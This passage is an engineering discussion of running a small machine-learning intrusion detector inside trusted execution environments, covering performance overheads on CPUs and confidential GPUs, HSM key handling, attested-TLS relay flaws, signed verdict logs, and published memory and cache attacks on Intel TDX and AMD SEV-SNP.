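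Verdicts also need protection as they leave the trusted execution environment. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) lists four ways to fake a result: inventing it, computing it on another device, using another model, or running only part of the program. A detector can rule out simple forgeries by attaching a cryptographic tag to each verdict and having the firewall check the tag before acting.

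The operator also keeps control over processor time. Pausing the virtual machine for longer than 5 milliseconds would make the example detector miss its deadline, and a firewall that fails open would then let the traffic through.

### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs

Intel's older technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects a single program in an enclave. The operating system stays outside, so there is less software to trust, but developers usually have to adapt the program. Early versions could protect only a limited amount of memory, and moving encrypted pages in and out of it was slow. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, instead use confidential virtual machines, which contain an entire operating system and run existing software unchanged.

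| Kind | What it protects | Advantage for a detector | Drawback for a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave (SGX) | One program | Little other software to trust | Developers must adapt the program; Intel is ending the product line |
| Confidential virtual machine (TDX, SEV-SNP) | A whole virtual machine | Existing detectors run unchanged | The guest operating system also has to be trusted; input passes through shared memory |
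| Confidential GPU with a confidential virtual machine | The virtual machine, the GPU and the link between them | Fast enough for large models | Every exchange with the GPU takes longer |

Intel announced in October 2026 that it would phase out SGX in favour of TDX. It had already dropped SGX from its processors for personal computers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to include SGX, and Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s. Mujtaba's *Intel Intros Diamond Rapids “Xeon 7” CPUs Built On 18A-P* gives 2027 as the launch year for Diamond Rapids. Operators with a working SGX detector therefore have several years to move it, but a new design should use a confidential virtual machine unless it needs SGX's smaller amount of trusted code.

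Most phones use Arm processors, whose established TEE is TrustZone. One common version of TrustZone allows only 32 megabytes of memory, and protected programs often cannot use the GPU. A detector with 10,000 weights needs just 40 kilobytes to store them, so the memory limit mainly affects larger models. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture can protect whole virtual machines. Abdollahi and colleagues found that it added an overhead of at most 22% for models ranging from image classifiers to a chat assistant. They counted instructions in a simulator because no suitable hardware existed yet, so the slowdown on a real phone could be quite different.

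### Overheads on ordinary processors

In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran Llama 2 language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters inside TDX and SGX, on processors with built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic. Throughput fell by less than 10%, and latency rose by less than 20%.

MobileNet, a compact image classifier designed for phones, is a closer match to a small detector. In *CONFBENCH*, De Murtas, D’Elia and colleagues found that it ran at close to normal speed under both TDX and SEV-SNP. Their first TDX results were much worse, but a firmware update made some programs up to ten times faster. An operator should therefore update the firmware before deciding that a TEE is too slow.

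Even a 20% increase in running time would hardly affect the example detector's ordinary verdicts. One pass would take 24 microseconds instead of 20, raising the load on one core from 20% to 24%. But the 220 passes of a full smoothing vote would take 5.28 milliseconds on one core and miss the deadline, so the detector would have to split each vote across cores. At 10,000 verdicts a second, the votes would keep 52.8 cores busy instead of 44. This would raise the load on the original 55 cores from 80% to 96%, and the operator would need 66 cores to bring it back to 80%.

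Input and output slow down more than calculation does, particularly under TDX. De Murtas and colleagues ran a test, implemented in six programming languages, that repeatedly writes large files. It took 17% to 75% longer in TDX than in an ordinary virtual machine. Under SEV-SNP, the times ranged from 11% shorter to 12% longer. The researchers attribute the difference to TDX's bounce buffers. The test wrote to disk, so it is only weak evidence of how quickly either system can receive packets.

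### Overheads on graphics processors

Most tests of confidential GPUs use language models, which produce text in short pieces called tokens. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a performance loss of under 7% for most queries on Nvidia's Hopper generation. The wait for the first token grew by 18% to 26% for the two smaller models tested, but barely changed on an H100 for the largest, which has 70 billion parameters.

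*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on a machine rented from Google Cloud. Throughput fell by 15% and 17% for two models. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the protected system's throughput instead of the unprotected system's. The model with more parameters lost more throughput, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that large models lose least. A likely reason is that this model uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, so it does less arithmetic per token than the smaller one.

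*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gap, with 45% to 70% higher throughput on the unprotected system. The test used a single H100 to serve three language models. The GPU could hold only one at a time, so it kept loading models over the encrypted link. A detector that keeps its model loaded avoids these transfers.

Three sources from 2026 cover the newer Blackwell generation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. Nvidia published its own tests in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) looks for the cause of the slowdown in protected runs.

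| Source | GPU | Setup | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100, H200 | One model stays loaded | Under 7% for most queries |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language models | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Google Cloud, fixed request rate | 15–17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Three models take turns | 31–41% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |
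| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Tuned software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Standard software | 30–40% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Standard software, GPU kept busy | 13–28% |

*Losses are relative to the unprotected system. Those for Wang and colleagues and for Martínez Ibarra and colleagues are recalculated from the published figures.*

The Blackwell results differ mainly because of software. Standard programs for serving language models save time by copying one result while the GPU computes the next. In confidential mode, the copies have to wait for each other, so this overlap no longer helps. When Yin and Wang turned the overlap off for one model, the loss fell from 21% to 9%. The loss also depends on demand. A GPU that received about one request a second lost only 1%, because it had spare capacity.

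None of these percentages measures how often a verdict would be late. Wang and colleagues, for instance, report averages and medians but not how long the slowest requests took.

### Why transfers matter more than arithmetic

The GPU itself runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. Nearly all the delay comes from communication between the GPU and the CPU.

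The CPU starts each step of a calculation, known as a kernel, by sending the GPU a command. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a command takes 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the system encrypts commands as well as data. In a test with 181 kernels, the total time rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they combined all the kernels into one command, the total rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. The increase in the first case is about 20 microseconds per kernel, so the 12-microsecond increase they measured for a single command is best treated as a minimum.

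Small copies also have a delay that does not depend on their size. On the B300, copying 32 bytes from the GPU took 17 microseconds without protection and 40 with it. Asad and Grunseid's transfer rate for 4-kilobyte blocks implies a similar time of about 32 microseconds.

Yin and Wang also report a setup time of about 330 microseconds per copy, but this cannot apply to every copy because some took only 40 microseconds in total. Copies into newly reserved memory slowed from 32 to 1,389 microseconds, while copies into memory reserved in advance slowed only from 25 to 31. A detector should therefore reserve its buffers at startup and reuse them.

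Encryption speed matters for large inputs. Yang and colleagues transferred encrypted data between the processor and GPU at about 3 gigabytes a second, and Yin and Wang at about 11, compared with 55 without protection. At those speeds, a file scanner would take 9 to 33 milliseconds to send a 100-megabyte file to the GPU, instead of 2. Users notice a delay after roughly 100 milliseconds.

### Small detectors with many tiny inputs

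Fixed delays take up a larger share of the total time for a flow detector than for a language model, because a flow detector does far less arithmetic for each exchange with the processor. Yang and colleagues saw this effect when they trained image classifiers on an H100. Throughput fell by 24% on average with 64 images per batch, but by only 7.3% with 1,024.

Fixed delays are therefore a better guide for a small detector than percentages. Suppose the example detector runs on a GPU as a network with three layers, each of which needs one kernel:

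| Step, for one flow | Ordinary GPU | Confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the features in | 17 µs | 40 µs |
| Start three kernels | 10 µs | 47 µs |
| Copy the verdict out | 17 µs | 40 µs |
| Total | 44 µs | 127 µs |
| Most verdicts a second, one at a time | 22,500 | 7,900 |

*Calculated from the measurements of Yin and Wang and of Asad and Grunseid, ignoring the arithmetic and assuming that copies take equally long in both directions.*

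The confidential GPU could not keep up with 10,000 flows a second, although one ordinary core can do the same work at 20% load. The slowdown is almost threefold, much larger than the 1% to 3% that Asad and Grunseid report for tuned language models.

Batching solves the throughput problem. The features of 32 flows, at 28 four-byte numbers each, fill less than 4 kilobytes, so copying them takes about as long as copying those of one flow, and the fixed delay falls to 4 microseconds per flow. But a batch takes 3.1 milliseconds to fill, so verdicts arrive much later than from an ordinary core. The detector can also open several contexts, which are independent sessions with the GPU, in one process or in several. Yin and Wang found that different contexts transfer data in parallel, while copies within one context run one at a time.

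The GPU becomes more attractive if the detector uses randomized smoothing. The processor can send each flow once, and the GPU can then create the 220 noisy copies, run the model on them and return only the vote. A batch of 32 flows requires 7,040 forward passes per exchange. For a model with 10,000 weights, these passes take about 141 million multiplications and additions, which a B300 could do in about 10 microseconds even at 1% of its peak speed. Filling the batch and communicating with the GPU would take about 3.2 milliseconds, leaving 1.8 milliseconds for everything else. On these estimates, one confidential GPU could replace the 44 busy cores, though an operator would have to test this with real traffic.

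### Getting packets into the TEE

A detector that reads every packet needs fast network input as well as a fast model. At 10 Gbit/s, the smallest packets arrive 67 nanoseconds apart, so even a short delay per packet makes the detector fall behind.

A program in an SGX enclave must leave the enclave and return whenever it makes an ordinary request to the network software. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) describes how to avoid this with the Data Plane Development Kit (DPDK), which lets a program read packets directly from the network card. The packet buffers must stay outside the enclave so that the card can write to them. The detector should copy each packet into the enclave before examining it, because the operator could otherwise change it between the check and the verdict.

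Confidential virtual machines have a similar problem. *CVM-Store* (2026) explains that incoming data lands in a shared bounce buffer and the virtual machine then copies it into private memory. DPDK avoids calls to the operating system but not this copy. According to the paper, no publicly available framework of this kind is known for modern confidential virtual machines, so an operator who wants one would have to adapt research code or write a new one.

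*Demystifying AMD SEV Performance Penalty for NFV Deployment* (2024) tests Snort, a widely used signature-based detector, in a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV. An earlier system, SEC-IDS, came close to normal speed by using DPDK, which reserves whole cores for network traffic. The 2024 design instead uses the operating system's network functions, which lowers performance. A dedicated sensor can spare cores for packets more easily than a shared cloud server.

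These systems match packets against signatures, whereas the studies of protected machine learning start with inputs already in memory. Neither De Murtas and colleagues nor the GPU studies in the table measured a small model fed by live packets, so an operator has to measure the full path from network card to verdict.

The simplest way to reduce the load on the TEE is to send it less data. If a network card summarizes the traffic first, the TEE receives 10,000 flow records (about 1.1 megabytes) per second instead of up to 14.88 million packets. This works well if the company that owns the traffic also controls the card, but an untrusted operator who controls it can falsify the features before they reach the protected model.

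A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), extends the protected area to devices such as network cards and GPUs. Yin and Wang expect it to shorten transfers, but it was not yet part of mainstream software when they wrote in May 2026.

### Splitting the model and computing on encrypted data

A TEE without a confidential GPU can still offload part of the work to an ordinary GPU. The GPU's speed makes this attractive for large models. *SpliTEE* (2026) found that a GPU generated text 10 to 27 times faster than a TDX-protected processor.

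The usual method hides the input with a mask, a set of random numbers that only the TEE knows. Suppose one step of the model multiplies three features by the weights 2, −1 and 3 and adds the results:

1. The features are 5, 4 and 1. The TEE adds the mask 7, 2 and 6 and sends 12, 6 and 7 to the GPU.
2. The GPU calculates 2 × 12 − 6 + 3 × 7 = 39 and returns it.
3. The TEE has already calculated the same sum for the mask alone, which is 30. It subtracts this and gets 9, the correct result for the original features.

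The TEE can offload steps to the GPU if they only multiply and add. It has to run the other steps itself, so data moves between the two many times during one forward pass. The GPU also sees the weights, so this method protects the traffic being inspected but not the model.

Other designs disguise the weights before sending them to the GPU. One such design, *Amulet* (2025), is 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than an unprotected GPU, a far larger slowdown than tuned software has on a confidential GPU. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks another recent scheme, ArrowCloak, by exploiting patterns that remain in the disguised weights. Abdollahi and colleagues add that even part of a model's weights can reveal information about its training data, and they recommend keeping the whole model inside the TEE.

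Encrypted computation removes the need to trust the hardware's protection. With homomorphic encryption, a server calculates on encrypted features without ever holding the key. With secure multiparty computation, several computers each hold a share of the data that reveals nothing by itself. Abdollahi and colleagues consider TEEs more efficient, because both alternatives require much more computation or communication. Homomorphic encryption also makes deadlines harder to meet, because the server's verdict is encrypted and a firewall cannot act on it until someone with the key decrypts it. These methods suit analysis after the fact better than blocking within 5 milliseconds.

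### Choosing between processor, GPU and split model

A confidential virtual machine on a CPU is the best choice for the example detector, because the model needs only a fraction of one core and its inputs never have to move to a GPU. The same applies to decision trees, stump ensembles and other small models. In tests by De Murtas and colleagues, TDX was slightly faster at computation but SEV-SNP handled input and output better, so a detector that reads every packet should be tested on both.

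A confidential GPU makes sense when there is enough arithmetic to outweigh the fixed delays. Li's large language models meet this condition because they need 220 passes for each certified verdict. A small model with a full smoothing vote may also meet it, as long as the GPU creates the noisy copies itself.

Splitting a small detector between the TEE and an unprotected GPU would be pointless, since exchanging data with the GPU takes longer than the 20 microseconds the model takes to run on a core. Splitting is worth considering only for a large model on a device that has no confidential GPU, and only if the owner can accept that someone may recover the weights. On a phone, a smaller model that fits entirely inside the TEE is usually safer.

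## Using hardware security modules and attestation to manage keys

A confidential virtual machine protects the model only while the machine is running. Between runs, the model is stored on disk as an encrypted file, and someone other than the machine's operator has to hold the key. A hardware security module (HSM) suits this job because it can use a key without revealing it. The detector needs the HSM when it starts, when its model changes and when it signs its log, but not for individual verdicts.

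### What an HSM does, and how fast

An HSM creates keys and uses them on request. Microsoft lists the usual operations for its cloud HSMs: encrypt, decrypt, sign, verify, and wrap or unwrap (encrypt or decrypt another key). AWS's *Key stores* explains that the HSMs behind Amazon's cloud never release keys unencrypted.

Some HSMs also run customers' own programs. The network-attached device described in Thales' *Luna Network HSM 7* does, and it has up to 64 megabytes of memory. That is enough for the example detector's 40 kilobytes of weights but not for a language model with 8 billion parameters. Even a small detector is poorly suited to an HSM, because it has to process input that attackers write, and a bug in it could endanger the keys stored there. Every flow would also have to travel to the HSM and back.

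HSMs are also too slow to handle every packet. The table compares two common kinds of digital signature, P-256 and RSA-2048. It includes figures for a small USB device, from Yubico's *YubiHSM 2 Device Specifications*, and the default limits for Amazon's shared key service, KMS, from AWS's *Request quotas*.

| Device or service | P-256 per second | RSA-2048 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, fastest model (Thales) | 22,000 | 10,000 |
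| Luna, slowest model (Thales) | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| CloudHSM, six HSMs (AWS) | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| CloudHSM, two HSMs (AWS) | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| KMS, default quota (AWS) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Managed HSM, one partition (Microsoft) | 330 | 900 |
| YubiHSM 2 (Yubico) | About 14 | About 7 |

*The YubiHSM rates are calculated from the time per signature.*

A 10 Gbit/s link can carry 14.88 million small packets a second, almost 700 times what the fastest device in the table can sign.

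The delay rules out HSM calls for single verdicts too. In Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary*, test programs sent encryption requests through a key-management server to an HSM on the same site. The network between server and HSM added only 0.23 milliseconds, but with ten programs sending requests, the slowest tenth of requests took more than 22.7 milliseconds, over four times the example's deadline. A second HSM raised throughput only slightly, so the HSM was probably not the bottleneck. The test used an older software release, and a program that calls the HSM directly should wait less. Placing the HSM farther away adds delay. Thales recommends a round trip of at most 25 milliseconds between server and HSM, which is acceptable for starting a detector but too long for a 5-millisecond verdict.

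### Starting a protected detector

At start-up, the owner has to get the model's key into the TEE without letting the machine's operator see it. A safe order is as follows:

1. Before delivery, the owner encrypts the model file with a random data key. The HSM wraps the data key with a master key that stays inside the device. The operator can then store both the file and the wrapped key on an ordinary disk.
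2. The confidential virtual machine starts, and the hardware records a fingerprint of its software. The detector creates a new key pair in protected memory and opens a connection to the owner's key service using TLS, the protocol that also secures websites.
3. The key service sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, so that nobody can reply with old evidence.
4. The detector requests attestation evidence from the hardware. In the field reserved for its own data, it puts a hash of the nonce, its new public key and a value derived from the secrets of this TLS connection.
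5. A verifier checks the hardware's signature, the firmware version and the detector's data field. It also compares the software's fingerprint with a list of approved versions and makes sure that debugging is off.
6. The HSM unwraps the data key. The key service encrypts it with the detector's new public key and sends it.
7. The detector decrypts the model, checks the owner's signature on it and starts work.

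Microsoft recommends the same division of work for large amounts of data, keeping only the top key in the HSM. Each start needs only one HSM operation, the unwrapping in step 6, so even a quarter-second delay would hardly matter.

In this design, the HSM relies on the key service to check the evidence. The key service also briefly handles the unwrapped data key in step 6, so an administrator who controlled the service could release the model to anyone. Microsoft faced a similar problem with its own staff, who have to patch and repair its cloud HSM servers. *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* describes Microsoft's solution, which combines the HSMs with confidential computing.

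After start-up, the key service gives the detector and the firewall a shared session key, which both keep in memory. The detector uses it to put a short authentication tag on each verdict. Tagging a verdict takes roughly a microsecond on an ordinary core and does not involve the HSM.

### When attested TLS reaches the wrong machine

The value from the TLS connection in step 4 prevents an attack in which genuine evidence arrives from the wrong machine. TLS normally confirms a server's name, but *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) points out that it gives no assurance about the state of the server's software. Attested TLS fills this gap by adding attestation evidence. Several products send the evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys.

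Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, show how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose a company's sensor sends flow records to a detector in a cloud whose operator wants to read them:

1. The sensor connects to what it takes for the detector but is really the operator's ordinary machine, and sends a nonce.
2. The ordinary machine passes the nonce to a genuine TEE, which returns valid evidence.
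3. The ordinary machine forwards the evidence to the sensor, which accepts it.
4. The sensor encrypts its flow records for the ordinary machine. The operator can read them all and answer "benign" every time.

This simple version of the attack works when the attestation evidence contains only a nonce. Adding the TEE's public key to the evidence stops the attack, because the operator's machine lacks the matching private key. The attack works again if the private key leaks, for example through a software bug or from another system that supplied the key.

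*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko et al., 2026) examines seven ways of linking attestation evidence to a TLS connection, using nonces, public keys, an early value from the handshake and combinations of these. Modelling in ProVerif, a program that searches protocol designs for attacks, showed that all seven were insecure because they tie the evidence to a server that TLS has not yet authenticated.

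The flaw has the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, on both AMD and Intel hardware. Sardar and colleagues found the same weakness in several other systems:

- Meta's confidential AI service and Edgeless Systems' Contrast were still vulnerable when they published their account in September 2026.
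- The company Privasys had switched to another method that month.
- The Confidential Computing Consortium's sample implementation was also vulnerable, and its public repository closed to changes in July.

In designs that include the public key, an attacker first has to obtain a private key from the TEE. Someone who can do that may have already broken much of the TEE's protection, which makes the flaw less alarming than one would expect from the score. But an attacker can also obtain a key without breaking into the TEE. Sardar and colleagues cite an AMD flaw that made some processors return poorly random numbers while reporting success, which could lead software to create predictable keys. Attestation should expose an impostor even if they hold a stolen TLS key, but it fails to do so in these designs.

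A related attack, which needs no relay, affects designs that replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, such as Intel's RA-TLS. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows that an attacker can divert the connection to a different server. A sensor should therefore check both the certificate and the evidence.

To fix this, the researchers recommend finishing the TLS handshake before exchanging evidence. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati et al., 2026) proposes a standard for doing so, based on an existing method for proving identity within an open TLS connection. The start-up sequence above follows the same order. This order adds one exchange of messages, which makes little difference to a detector that keeps its connections open for hours. The ProVerif proofs cover only connections in which the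 TEE is the server. During start-up the TEE is the client, but linking the evidence to the connection is a precaution that adds little overhead there too.

The developers of Cocos AI chose a smaller change, tying the evidence to the keys that protect the handshake, as Oina and Miladinovic describe in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*. This is an improvement, but TLS encrypts the data itself with different keys derived later. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two more advisories, both rated 9.1. One concerned software that could accept AMD evidence with an empty data field, so a verifier has to reject missing values as well as wrong ones.

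Two other proposals suit particular situations:

- *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) adds evidence for each connection without changes to existing programs, which would help with an older detector.
- *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds proof that the machine belongs to an organization that can keep attackers away from the hardware. This makes sense for a reputable cloud provider. It would not help a security firm whose detector runs on the server of a customer it does not trust.

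### Signing model updates and rotating keys

The launch fingerprint does not cover models that the detector loads later, so the owner signs each new model with a key in the HSM. The detector accepts only models with a valid signature. The signature should cover everything that affects the verdicts and their certificates: the weights, the feature scaling, the decision threshold, the noise level σ and a version number. An operator who could change only the scaling could reduce the number of bytes that a certified radius covers.

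Thales' HSMs can require several people to approve the use of a key, so one dishonest employee could not sign an update alone. A valid signature is not evidence of a model's quality, so accuracy tests and new robustness certificates have to come before signing.

The version number helps prevent rollback, in which the operator reinstalls an old signed model whose mistakes attackers already know. After a restart, a TEE has no reliable record of the newest version it has loaded, because the operator controls the disk. The key service can solve this by using a new data key for each version and no longer releasing old keys.

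Rotating the master key is quick because the model files don't have to be re-encrypted. The HSM unwraps each data key and wraps it again with the new master key. For 1,000 customers with one data key each, this takes 2,000 operations, or about a second at the rates Microsoft gives for 256-bit AES keys. Rotation does not lock out someone who has already copied a data key. The owner would have to encrypt the next model with a new data key and accept that the thief can still read the old model.

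Some HSM services can't do all these jobs. AWS lets customers connect KMS to their own HSMs through custom key stores. It says these stores don't support signing keys or automatic rotation, and advises against using them unless regulations require one. A custom key store could therefore protect a model file but could not sign an update or a log.

### Signing 10,000 verdicts a second

A signed log lets an operator prove later what the detector decided, for instance after a break-in. Signing every verdict separately would take 10,000 signatures a second. Of the devices and services in the table, only Thales' fastest model could sign at that rate, running at 45% load with P-256 and with no spare capacity with RSA-2048. A cluster of six Amazon HSMs would be too slow, and Microsoft's service would need 31 single-partition instances.

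A hash tree reduces this to one signature a second. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, here 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same one. The detector builds the tree in three steps:

1. It hashes each of the second's 10,000 records.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root, is left. This takes 14 rounds, because 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384.
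3. It sends the root to the HSM, which signs it.

To prove that one record was in the log, the operator presents the record, its position, the signed root and the 14 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. Anyone can then recalculate the root and compare it with the signed one. The hashes take 14 × 32 = 448 bytes and a P-256 signature takes 64, so the proof is 512 bytes long.

| Batch | Signatures a second | Longest wait for the batch | Size of one proof | Signatures stored per day |
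|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | None | 64 bytes | 55 GB |
| 10 ms | 100 | 10 ms | 288 bytes | 553 MB |
| 100 ms | 10 | 100 ms | 384 bytes | 55 MB |
| 1 second | 1 | 1 second | 512 bytes | 5.5 MB |

*Calculated for 10,000 verdicts a second and P-256 signatures. The wait excludes the HSM's response time.*

With one-second batches, a record waits half a second on average, plus perhaps 20 milliseconds for the HSM. This does not delay verdicts, because the firewall checks only the authentication tag. The tree takes about 20,000 hashes a second, which would use only 2% of one core even at a microsecond each.

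A few details determine whether the log is trustworthy:

- Each root should include the previous one, or the operator could delete a whole second without leaving a gap.
- The detector should also send the signed roots to someone outside the operator's control, because a chain alone does not reveal that its latest part is missing.
- The HSM should sign roots only for a detector that has passed attestation. Otherwise the operator could have it sign an invented log.
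- Each record needs some random bytes. Flow records can be easy to guess, and someone who receives a proof could test guesses against the neighbouring hash.

If the machine crashes, the records since the last signature have no proof. An operator could hide a verdict by cutting the power before the next signature, which comes within a second. Shorter batches narrow this window, and any network or cloud HSM in the table can easily produce ten signatures a second.

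### The cost of post-quantum signatures

Large quantum computers could forge P-256 and RSA signatures, which matters for logs and models that must stay trustworthy for many years. The US standard ML-DSA is designed to resist such attacks. On ordinary processors, *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) measured 185 microseconds to sign and 46 to verify with the smallest version, ML-DSA-44. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) found similar signing times, between 140 and 270 microseconds across the three versions.

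Size is a bigger problem than speed. ML-DSA signatures are 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for P-256. If the TEE signed every verdict itself with ML-DSA-44, it would keep 1.9 cores busy and produce about 2.1 terabytes of signatures a day. Some verdicts would also wait longer than others, because ML-DSA discards unsuitable signing attempts and tries again. If the TEE instead grouped verdicts in a hash tree and signed once a second, storage would fall to about 210 megabytes a day, but each proof would grow to about 2.9 kilobytes.

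SLH-DSA, a more conservative standard that relies only on hashing, takes 14 to 557 milliseconds to produce a signature of 7.9 to 35.7 kilobytes. It is too slow for signing individual verdicts but reasonable for model updates, which an owner might sign once a day. Even the slowest version could sign one log root a second. These are software timings, and an HSM may be slower. Thales' device supports ML-DSA, and Amazon's KMS has a default quota of 1,000 ML-DSA requests a second, the same as for P-256.

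### How often to attest again

Attestation evidence describes the TEE at one moment, so the detector should attest again whenever it restarts, loads a new model or opens a new connection to the key service. It should also attest on a timer, because the verifier may have withdrawn approval of a firmware version since the last check.

Expiring session keys are a practical way to enforce the timer. If keys last an hour, a detector that can no longer pass attestation loses them within an hour, but it can deliver up to 36 million verdicts before then. Shorter intervals are feasible. A thousand detectors attesting every hour make about one request every four seconds, and attesting every minute makes about 17 a second. An hour is a sensible starting point for an ordinary network, with immediate revocation for emergencies.

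Even frequent attestation checks can miss an attacker who takes over the detector through a malicious input, because the launch fingerprint stays the same while the program runs. Some TEEs let software add later events, such as loading a new model, to their measurements, but these measurements do not reveal changes that the software fails to record.

### What happens when a key service fails

A running detector has everything it needs for verdicts in memory, so a short outage of the HSM or verifier does not stop it, but restarts and model updates have to wait. The log can continue without signatures, since an hour of unsigned roots takes only 115 kilobytes. Each root includes the previous one, so a single signature on the latest root covers the whole backlog once the HSM returns. Until then, the operator could alter the log if the TEE crashed and lost its copy of the roots.

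A key's expiry time determines how long an outage the detector can survive. If keys last an hour and the detector renews them every 30 minutes, it can always survive a 30-minute outage. AWS promises 99.999% availability for keys in its standard store, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, but makes no availability promise for custom key stores. Microsoft warns that one of an HSM's three partitions may be unavailable during maintenance, and advises customers who need guaranteed throughput to plan for the capacity of a single partition.

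If keys expire during an outage, the operator has to choose between passing traffic and blocking it, as with late verdicts. In the owner's data centre, extending the keys for a few hours and raising an alarm is reasonable. On a customer's server, an extension would let the customer keep a withdrawn model running by blocking the connection to the verifier. The keys there should expire on time, and the TEE needs a clock that the customer cannot slow down.

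Mass restarts load the key service more heavily than normal operation. After a power failure, 1,000 detectors may ask for their keys at once. Unwrapping those keys takes about half a second on one of Microsoft's partitions, but logging in can take longer. HashiCorp's *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m.medium Instance Type* reports that logins to one type of Amazon HSM slowed sharply when many clients connected at once. Amazon released a fix in December 2025. Detectors should retry after random delays so they do not all return at the same moment.

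Keeping a second detector running on a separate power supply, with its keys loaded, avoids most of these delays. Some TEEs can also encrypt a key so that only the same program on the same machine can recover it. The detector could then restart without the HSM, but it would also restart after the owner had withdrawn approval, so the encrypted copy needs an expiry date too.

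## What attacks on trusted hardware do to the guarantees

A key service releases the model's key to any machine whose attestation evidence passes its checks. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several ways to read the memory of protected machines and to forge that evidence. Some attacks require a device attached to the server's memory, and others need only control of the server's software. These attacks leave some of a detector's evasion certificates unaffected, but they can also lead to the loss of the whole model.

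### Attacks through the memory connection

Data travels between the processor and the memory modules over connections that anyone with physical access to the server can reach. An interposer is a small circuit board inserted between the two. A passive interposer only records the traffic, while an active one interferes with it.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, a passive attack on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. The equipment costs less than 1,000 dollars. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the attack can build a dictionary that translates encrypted values back into plain ones because the same value at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including the secret keys that sign attestation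 evidence, taken from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can forge evidence that a program is running inside a TEE when it isn't. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential GPUs.

Two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM, an active attack, could read and alter protected memory on Intel processors and plant backdoors in virtual machines on AMD processors, according to The Hacker News.

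*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an active attack on DDR5 memory. A device built from $159 worth of parts makes the memory discard chosen writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The encryption does not detect this because the old data still decrypts correctly. TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX all lack freshness, the guarantee that memory holds the latest value written to it.

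The attacker must control the server's software and have physical access to the machine once, for a few minutes, to install the device. On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and they could restore the original data afterwards to hide the attack. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the launch fingerprint of a legitimate one, so it passed attestation.

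The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers demonstrated the debug-mode attack only in TDX's default mode. But a stricter optional mode does not prevent the forged fingerprint, which is enough by itself to steal a detector's model. The malicious machine can present its forged evidence to the owner's key service and receive the model's data key, which the HSM would unwrap without exposing its master key.

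### Attacks through software

*SKYFALL*, published in November 2026, shows that an attacker who controls only the hypervisor can recover sensitive data that AMD processors leave in their cache. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the contents of a protected machine's registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on. In one test, the registers held a disk-encryption key. The researchers had altered the test machine to pause while the key was there, but they say a real attacker could step through the program until it appeared. Even a leak of a few bytes at a time is serious for a detector, because a 32-byte key is enough to decrypt the whole model file.

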